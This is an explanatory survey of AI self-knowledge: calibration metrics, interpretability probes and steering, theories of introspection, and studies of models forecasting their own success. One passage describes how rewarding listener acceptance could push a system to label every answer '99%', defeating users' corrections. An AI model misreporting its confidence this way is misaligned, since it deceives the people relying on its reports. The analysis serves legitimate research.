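# Self-knowledge and self-report in AI systems: predicting oneself and informing others

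## What self-knowledge and self-report mean for an AI system

Self-knowledge in an AI system is information the system has about itself, including what it can do, how it tends to behave, whether the answer it has just given is right, and what happened inside it as it produced that answer. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because anyone can ask them about themselves and get a fluent reply. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes. But *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition of the word for language models, and many papers use it for any system that revises its own output.

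An addition problem shows how a fluent reply can be wrong about the very thing it describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

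The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It described the method schools teach, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The last-digit path roughly matches the first step, but nothing the researchers traced matches the carrying or the separate sum of the tens. They also traced the sum again within the conversation where they had asked the question, and found the same two paths.

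*Circuit Tracing* sets out the tracing method, which replaces parts of the model with more readable components that approximate them and then follows each component's influence on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. In a journal citation where the same "6 plus 9" component helps to predict the year 1995, they replaced it with a "9 plus 9" component, and the prediction became 1998. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar style of arithmetic in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where an addition circuit also runs several computations in parallel, each ambiguous by itself. The evidence for the two paths is therefore good, but the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does no carrying anywhere is weaker, since an incomplete tracing could miss it.

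Self-knowledge has two uses that should be kept apart, because a system can get a sum right while wrongly explaining how it did so. Self-monitoring is a system's use of information about its own processing to guide what it does next, whether or not it can put that information into words. Self-report is a statement a system makes to someone else about its own states, abilities, behaviour or reasons.

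A coding agent can both monitor itself and report on itself within a minute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that takes the model through rounds of reasoning, acting and observing the result. Suppose the agent writes a patch for a bug, some internal signal marks the patch as doubtful, and the agent reruns the tests before going on. This is self-monitoring, and the agent doesn't have to put the doubt into words. If the agent then tells its user that it is 70% sure the patch works, that is a self-report. The report's value depends on whether it helps the user make a better choice between merging the patch and reading it line by line. Whether self-monitoring and self-report make the same demands on a system is a question of theory as well as measurement.

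### How a language model comes to talk about itself

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These probabilities are a kind of confidence, and researchers can read them without asking the model. A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbal confidence. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the "90" is another token that was likely at that point in the text, and it may not match the probability the model gave to its answer.

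A language model turns incoming text into output probabilities through successive stages of computation called layers. A small model such as Qwen3-4B has 36 of them. At each layer, the network holds a long vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. Some parts of the layer transform these vectors one token at a time, while other parts, called attention, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

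Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it by human authors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, or with rewards for good responses, and turns the general predictor into an assistant with a name and a manner of its own. (Post-training is the umbrella term for everything after pretraining.)

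Human text is full of people describing their reasons, doubts and feelings, so a model that predicts such text well will produce similar descriptions whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study of whether models can detect their own internal states, calls the training data "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". In the addition case, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide and so developed its own method. Attention might still give the model access to traces of that method when it writes the explanation. But pretraining does little to encourage the use of those traces, because the most likely next words are the ones a person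 would have written, and people explain addition by describing how they carry the 1.

A true statement by a model about itself does not prove that the model examined its internal state. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its fine-tuning included that sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* calls such reports accurate but ungrounded, because the words would have been the same even if the internal facts had been different.

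Some self-reports may not be like this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, whose contents the model can report when asked. They account for less than a tenth of its internal activity, and Claude reports much less well on the rest. When the researchers had Claude work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the pattern for "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Perhaps a model can report an intermediate result but not the method that produced it. The two-path addition looks like a method the model can't report, though this is an inference from two separate studies of different models.

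### Reading and changing hidden states

To check a self-report against what happens inside a model, researchers need a way to read its hidden states without relying on the model's own words. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. For example, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports separate probes for every layer of Qwen3-4B, trained to predict properties such as which digit the model was producing in a long addition and whether that digit was correct. The probes' success at predicting the arithmetic quantities jumped at layer 24.

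A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to change what those states represent, and observing the effect on the output. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, showing that the model was using the pattern.

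Such tests often fail, as the carried 1 illustrates. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carries from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton then tried to flip a carry and change the matching digit of the answer. Steering along the direction the probe had found did not work, and copying in hidden states from a matched problem with the opposite carry never gave the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. A more elaborate method, which learns which part of the hidden state to swap, succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may not rely on the carry information at all, or may spread it across places the interventions missed; Dalton's results don't show which. Finding a readable carry inside Claude 3.5 Haiku would therefore not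 be enough to show that its explanation in the opening example is true.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two ways, and a system may have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. (Liu and colleagues list it as metacognitive sensitivity.)

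Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets four of them right, and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The confidence scores rank the answers well, since the share of right answers falls as confidence falls. But the scores are far too high, averaging 82% when only 40% of the answers are right.

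Three standard measures pick up different parts of this. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the top row adds 0.84. The second row adds 1.96 and the third 0.98. The total is 3.78, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.378, where zero is perfect. That is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by answering "50%" every time.

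Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

With the three rows as bins, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.42. The choice of bins can change the result, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out.

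AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four right and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 90% has higher confidence than five wrong ones and ties with one, for 5.5 points. The right answer at 80% has higher confidence than two wrong ones, ties with three and is lower than one, for 3.5 points. The total is 20 points out of 24, or an AUROC of 0.83.

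So the model ranks its answers well but is badly calibrated. Relabelling 90%, 80% and 70% as 75%, 25% and 0% fixes the calibration, reducing the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.15, while the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order has not changed. Fitting the new labels to the same ten answers overstates the improvement, so in practice one fits them on one set of questions and checks them on another. Relabelling cannot help a model that is well calibrated but ranks its answers poorly. For example, a model that assigned 40% confidence to all ten answers would be perfectly calibrated on this set but have an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

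Which fault matters more depends on how the numbers are used. An agent that retries every answer below 85% would do well with the original numbers, because it would retry six answers, five of them wrong. It needs a sensible threshold, which it could get from past results, but the numbers don't need to match how often the answers are right. A user who takes "80%" at face value is much worse off, because three out of four answers rated 80% are wrong.

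Real models can differ from this invented one. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their chances before and after answering 100 problems. One model's ratings after answering had an AUROC of 0.745 and an ECE of 0.112, so they separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat less well than the invented model's ratings but were far better calibrated.

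### Monitoring and control

A good confidence signal has no effect until something acts on it. The standard account of how that happens comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a paper on human memory. It divides a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the reverse flow, which can start, continue or stop an action at the object level. Self-monitoring by an AI system, as in the coding agent that reruns its tests, requires both monitoring and control.

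Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism "spylike" if it has information about a system but no control over it. A coding agent that marks a patch as doubtful but submits it anyway fits this description. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which applies their framework to language models, adds the reverse case of control without monitoring, in which a blanket policy treats good and bad outputs alike. An example is a coding agent that reruns the tests after every patch, however sure it is.

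Monitoring can be poor even when both flows are in place. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain, much as an optician might study a telescope's distortions instead of trusting the view through it. But they insist that an imperfect report can matter a great deal, because the system may be using the same imperfect information to guide its own behavior.

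This loop does not include informing anyone else, and neither does a more recent account of metacognition from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides metacognition into knowledge of oneself, monitoring and control. It puts confidence calibration and noticing errors under monitoring, and correcting errors under control.

Current language models may be better at judging their own abilities than at using those judgments to control their work. Cao and colleagues found that the self-ratings of nine models predicted which answers were right, but the time the models spent reasoning did not vary consistently with how hard they rated a problem for themselves. The researchers then built a harness to act on the ratings. It took one rating from Claude Sonnet 4.6 before the model started a problem and another after each attempt, then applied a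 rule fitted to that model's past ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or request another attempt. Over 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of that gain surely comes from allowing more than one attempt, but making four attempts at every question and combining them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost. The ratings were useful for deciding which problems needed more work but poor at picking the best of several attempts at the same problem, so the harness did not pass them to the step that chose the final answer.

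## What controlling oneself and informing others each require

Nelson and Narens describe a loop of monitoring and control within a single system. People also tell each other how sure they are. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) argue in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that this requires another kind of metacognition with a separate function.

According to Shea and colleagues, implicit metacognition controls processes within one agent. When a person judges the length of a line, for example, a population of neurons in the visual cortex may represent the length by its average firing rate. The spread of firing rates across the population then carries information about how reliable the estimate is. If the brain gives the estimate less weight when the spread is large, they count that as metacognition, even though the person never thinks about the reliability of their eyesight.

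Explicit metacognition puts such information into a form a person can state, and Shea and colleagues think its distinctive function is coordination between agents. A learning process in one person's head can use any signal in that head but none in anyone else's. Two people making a joint decision therefore need to tell each other how reliable their impressions are, so that they can give more weight to the more reliable one.

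The evidence for implicit control is fairly good. People slow down after errors they do not know they have made, and one neurological patient adapted to the difficulty of a task while feeling no mental effort. Monkeys, rats and pigeons decline hard choices when an experiment lets them. Studies of explicit confidence find that people who judge a visual stimulus together do better when they tell each other how sure they are, and that mock jurors consider both a witness's confidence and how well it has matched the facts. These findings show that sharing confidence helps groups, but not that explicit metacognition evolved for that purpose, and Shea and colleagues call the evidence for their hypothesis limited. They predict that preventing people from discussing confidence during an unfamiliar joint task will harm performance in a way that preventing them from discussing the task itself will not.

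### Reading one's own mind

*Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading* summarises the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of self-knowledge. In his account, people's faculty for "mindreading", which means working out what others think, want and feel, evolved for understanding other people. People learn about their own judgments and decisions by turning this faculty on themselves, using their own behaviour and other perceptible evidence. *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?* draws on this view to suggest that people typically don't know what they mean to say until they have said it.

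Shea and colleagues use a caricature of two hunters and a rabbit to contrast their view with theories that metacognition exists for mindreading. On those theories, metacognition lets one hunter infer that the other has seen the rabbit. On Shea and colleagues' view, it lets a hunter tell the other that his own sighting of the rabbit is reliable. The two positions partly overlap, since Shea and colleagues allow that people sometimes infer their confidence from indirect cues. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* combines parts of both. It holds that people interpret their own minds with much the same resources they use to interpret other people's, and that the demands of conversation helped lead them to apply those resources to themselves.

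Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people explain their own behaviour by interpreting it. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. *Stranger than Fiction* treats the case as an example of confabulation, in which a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway, without intending to deceive.

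A later experiment in the same paper is more telling because it compares people who went through an experience with people who only heard about it. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job, in which the experimenters varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities, then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file estimated the same influences from a one-line description of each detail. The two groups' estimates correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the quality. For intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' at 0.98. So the participants were right about how they had judged intelligence, but apparently knew no more about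 it than an outsider with the same ideas about intelligence.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies do not rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for example if interrupted in the middle of a choice. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* describes psychologists as still divided over how much people know about how they choose.

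Knowing why one did something also differs from knowing how likely it is to succeed. Shea and colleagues point out that people are very wrong about the information they use to catch a ball, but can usefully tell a teammate how sure they are of the catch. So Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds 36 and 59 does not show whether the model could report how likely its sum is to be right.

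### How a system can notice its own error

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives a mathematical account of where confidence comes from. Suppose a person has to say whether a stimulus is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). She receives noisy evidence X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ². She answers "right" if X is positive and "left" otherwise.

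In a first-order model, her confidence comes from the same X that decided her answer. If the two directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X|/σ²))

Since |X| is never negative, this is never below 0.5. She would have given the other answer if the evidence had favoured it, so she can be unsure but cannot conclude that she has probably made a mistake.

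She can in what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional model, where more evidence arrives after she has answered. If σ² is 1 and the first piece of evidence is 0.3, she answers "right" with 65% confidence. A second piece of −1.1 then brings the total to −0.8, and her confidence that "right" was correct drops to 17%, which gives her good reason to change her answer.

Fleming and Daw's second-order model separates the signal behind the choice from the signal behind the confidence, which are usually correlated but not identical. To judge its choice, the system combines its confidence signal with the action it just took and its beliefs about how reliable both signals are, much as it would judge another person's decision. In one of their simulations, confidence is about 0.7 even when the confidence signal is neutral, because the system treats having chosen the answer as evidence that it is correct.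 Such a system catches most errors when its confidence signal is accurate and differs from the choice signal. As the two signals converge, it reduces to a first-order system and stops catching errors.

Under the model, people should judge their confidence better after they have acted than before, because the action is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an earlier experiment with anagrams, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments with the same result. However, late evidence is enough to catch an error, without the full second-order model. Yeung and Summerfield's (2012) review of research on people, *Metacognition in human decision-making*, concluded that confidence judgments and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision.

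A language model can overcome the first-order limit without second-order computation. After writing an answer, it runs again with that answer as input, and this additional computation can work like evidence that arrives after a decision. The software also picks tokens partly at random, so the model may output an answer to which the network gave a lower probability than some alternative. The original probabilities are then enough to detect the error. Self-correction alone therefore does not show that a model represents its own decision process.

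### A threshold for control, a scale for listeners

To control itself, a system needs only a signal that ranks its answers well and a threshold learned from past results, as with the agent that retried every answer below 85%. To inform a listener, the system must also express that signal in words, use a scale the listener shares, and have no reward for distorting what it says. Shea and colleagues list a shared scale for confidence among their open questions even for people.

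Suppose a system answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidence statements to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. If the system answers everything, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong and scores zero. If it has learned to abstain whenever its confidence is only "90%", it gets 35 right and 15 wrong and scores 20. A perfectly calibrated system with the same two groups of answers would abstain on the same group and also score 20.

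Someone who believes the stated numbers expects 94 or 95 right answers and gets 50. If acting on a wrong answer loses this person four points instead of one, it is worth acting only on answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. Both stated numbers are above that threshold, so the person acts on all 100 answers and loses 150 points, when ignoring the system would have lost none.

A listener with records of enough answers and their outcomes could correct for this by reading "99%" as 70% and "90%" as 30%. From fifty past cases of "99%", the listener could estimate the true figure to within about 13 percentage points, which is rough but far better than believing the 99%.

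The repair works only while the questions stay similar. In the original set, a right answer was 7/3 times as likely as a wrong one to come with "99%". If the system moves to harder questions and gets only 20% right, but its signal separates right from wrong answers as well as before, the odds that a "99%" answer is right become 0.25 × 7/3, or about 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. A listener who still reads "99%" as 70% is badly wrong again. The system also needs to revise its own threshold, since answering at "99%" now loses more points than it earns. It can do so if it sees its results, but a listener who only hears the statements may not know that anything has changed.

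No amount of record-keeping helps if the system says "99%" every time, because the listener then has nothing to separate the good answers from the bad. Incentives can push a system into exactly this. Suppose its developers reward it whenever a listener accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Once listeners learn to accept only answers marked "99%", the system does best by marking everything "99%", and their correction stops working. Rewarding accuracy avoids the problem. If the true probability of being right is p and the system states q, its expected Brier penalty is

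p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q equals p, so a system whose only goal is to minimize the penalty does best by reporting honestly.

Control and communication overlap somewhat. A system whose stakes change from task to task needs a different confidence threshold for each, and once it has learned enough thresholds, it has effectively learned the whole confidence scale. A system that combines several models faces the same problem as a listener, because it has to compare one model's "90%" with another's.

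### How much a report can tell a listener

Call the correctness of an answer Y, the system's internal signal S and its report R. If the report depends on correctness only through the signal, then anyone who knew S would learn nothing more about Y from R. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Before the system in the example says anything, each answer is as likely to be right as wrong, which is one bit of uncertainty. After either statement, 0.88 bits remain, so each statement gives the listener about 0.12 bits on average. If the two statements stand for the only two values of the internal signal, better wording or more decimal places can't raise that figure. The listener loses no information by correcting "99%"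 to "70%" and "90%" to "30%", because relabelling the statements doesn't change the figure. If the system said "99%" every time, the figure would fall to zero.

The limit doesn't apply when the report is also based on another source of information about correctness. A coding agent might decide whether to submit a patch based on a quick internal signal, then rerun the tests before writing to its user. Its message can then be more reliable than the signal that controlled its action. A model might also have learned during training that it often gets dates wrong, and mention this regardless of its current signal. If a model's verbal confidence predicts correctness better than a signal researchers read from its hidden states, the inequality still holds, and the verbal confidence must be partly based on other information. If the internal signal predicts correctness better, some information was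 lost in producing the verbal report.

### Competing definitions of introspection

Much of the argument over whether language models introspect is about what the word means. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a "lightweight" definition under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. On this view, a model could introspect by inferring its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks its words, from the style of its own text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* objects that it is easy to think of causal routes that should not count, so the definition needs to specify which ones do.

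To inform someone about a particular answer, a model needs roughly what Comsa and Shanahan require: words that are accurate because they vary with the state they describe. A general warning such as "I often get long multiplications wrong" doesn't have to meet this requirement, since it may be useful even if the model is only repeating a fact it learned in training. For self-monitoring, the state has to affect what the model does, but the model doesn't have to describe it. A related definition by Kammerer and Frankish, which Zakharova groups with the lightweight one in *Missing the Subject*, suits self-monitoring better. It requires a system to represent its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

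Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that it must yield information about internal states more reliably than a process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Guessing the temperature from text fails this test if anyone else could read the same text and guess just as accurately. The participants in Nisbett and Wilson's job-file study would fail it too. Self-monitoring does not need privileged access, since an agent can check its work well by rerunning its tests, which anybody could do. A listener needs the speaker to have privileged access only when the alternative is to work out the answer independently with the same effort. A busy user can still benefit from a warning that an expert reviewer could have given.

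*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different description. The third criterion, internality, requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through text the model has already written. A model that detects that it has been jailbroken (tricked into breaking its rules) by rereading its own strange replies does not meet this criterion. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation of the state, which means it must internally represent the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it.

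A thought experiment in the study shows what this last criterion adds. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true and its cause is internal, but nothing in the model recognised the state before the word came out. The study has only indirect evidence of such recognition, from concept injection, in which experimenters plant a concept in the model's hidden states and ask whether it notices an unexpected thought. Saying the planted word would not by itself answer that question.

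Of these criteria, accuracy and grounding matter most to a listener who wants to know about a current state. Internality matters when the text does not reveal the state, or when the system must abstain before writing anything. In other cases, rereading its own output can work well for both control and reporting. Neither use strictly requires metacognitive representation, since the model that said "love" told the truth. All four criteria apply to what a model says, so they don't cover silent self-monitoring, although according to a footnote in the study, a model could introspect without showing it in its responses.

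In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that represents something about another internal state. They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its hidden states, even to judge whether a film review is positive, so merely using them does not count as introspection.

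Singh and colleagues' main example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state's vector grows longer than some limit. The rule might be right nearly every time without monitoring the state as such. They admit that they have no direct test for the difference between such a rule and real monitoring. They suggest that stronger evidence would be a state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that other parts of the model use for purposes such as hedging, and that tracks actual tampering even when vector length does not. Shea and colleagues require less. They count the spread of firing rates as a metacognitive representation as soon as the brain uses it for control.

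The length rule would be enough for a system that only had to halt when someone tampered with it, and it would give a listener a true warning. So neither use needs second-order representation while conditions stay the same. But if long vectors began to appear for reasons other than tampering, the rule would raise false alarms, while a system that represented the tampering itself should not.

### Objections to applying the word to language models

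Some critics doubt that any of this should be called introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives reasons to think current models are unlikely to have the ability. Pretraining does little to encourage a model to examine its own hidden states. If training did produce an introspective skill, it might cover only one kind of state. And "I" in the training text almost never refers to the model. A model writing Spider-Man's dialogue can state his values without examining any of its own, and it may produce the assistant's lines the same way. These are reasons to look for simpler explanations of a true self-report, but they do not rule out introspection. According to the essay, deliberate training could probably produce it.

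Zakharova's first conceptual objection is that introspection needs a subject that lasts through the process, with memories, beliefs and desires linked by the right kind of cause. A chatbot rereads a written record of the conversation at every step, but Zakharova argues that a record is not that kind of link. One could reply that a subject might exist just long enough to introspect during a single run of the network. Zakharova takes this reply seriously and offers a further argument that does not depend on a lasting subject. Using self-knowledge to control oneself or inform others does not depend on a lasting subject either, since a warning about a faulty patch is just as useful if no subject persists after giving it.

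Zakharova next argues that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state one is reporting. I may be wrong about whether I am hungry or angry, but I can't notice hunger by introspection and wonder whose it is. A model that guesses its temperature from a passage of text can make this mistake, because another model might have written the passage. This could matter in practice when one model takes over a conversation from another, since "I was unsure about that step" may then describe the wrong system. But the argument is strongest against reports that a model bases on text, and a report that met the internality criterion would not rest on such public evidence.

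The last objection is that lightweight definitions of introspection are too broad. Zakharova imagines a heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, adjust the temperature together and send updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova replies that their definition does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so a system they count as introspecting could use the same mechanism. This is a fair objection to using "introspection" so broadly. The example also shows how little controlling oneself and informing others can require, because the heating system does both without introspecting in any demanding sense. Its messages are easy to use because the thermostats and the owner both use degrees.

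## Predicting success and noticing errors: behavioural tests

To test whether a model can predict its own success, one can ask it for a forecast, let it try the task and compare the forecast with the result. This doesn't require settling what introspection is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two quantities that later tests still build on. To measure P(True), the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability, estimated before the model answers, that it will get the question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, counted the correct ones, and trained the model to predict that share through an extra output.

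P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, but a few examples largely fixed this. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, and Kadavath and colleagues suggested that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on short Python programs, 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. On these unfamiliar tasks the forecasts were mostly too low, whereas later models' forecasts are too high. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that the model might have learned how hard a question is in general, and not whether it knows the answer itself. The same concern applies to nearly all the later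 work.

P(IK) is a forecast of success, while P(True) is a check for errors in existing work. Acting on either one, for example by declining the task, trying again or asking for help, is a third ability. People often treat all three as a single ability, a model "knowing what it knows", but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Forecasts before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python exercises, then had them attempt the exercises separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which exercises they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC, a measure of how well the forecasts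 separated solved from unsolved exercises, tended to rise with general capability. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, the text some models write before replying, so that models could not solve an exercise before giving their forecast. Models might forecast better with hidden reasoning turned on.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well models forecast their own success at terminal tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository, from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and by 22 and 38 points for two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and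 Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Overconfidence persists in much stronger models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (August 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its forecasts were much better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to settle them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with those 17.

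Nine successes are too few to estimate an AUROC precisely, and they were not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The overconfidence would probably also be smaller on problems that someone else had chosen, because picking problems for their high forecasts tends to select forecasts that are too high.

Kadavath and colleagues' worry about difficulty applies to all three studies. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task can address it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with small Qwen2.5 agents that carry out household chores in a text-based game and state their confidence at every step. Before any special training, one agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 across different tasks, but only 0.65 across runs of the same task. A rule that used only the number of steps taken scored 0.75. *Hard Issue,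 Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly argues that when a system predicts coding agents' failures, a high AUROC can reflect the difficulty of the issue or the ability of the model, and reveal little about whether a particular run has gone wrong.

There is good evidence that models can rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed, but much weaker evidence that they do this using knowledge about themselves. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants to decide which tasks to delegate. It does matter for an agent that needs to notice that its current attempt is failing, because knowing that the task is hard doesn't help with that.

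### Forecasts during the task

Barkan and colleagues followed ten models through 499 software repairs and asked for a new forecast of success after every action. They had expected forecasts to improve as a model became familiar with a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs they went on to complete, which raised their AUROC at first. They then slowly gained confidence on the failures too, until their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

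*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts before, during and after 100 harder repairs. Each forecast came from a separate copy of the same model, which had access to the code and any work done by then.

| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
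| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude's forecasts fell to 17% by the three-quarter mark, which was slightly too pessimistic, and they did not help tell good runs from bad ones. Their AUROC at that point was 0.52, and they had fallen slightly further on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last of these checks.

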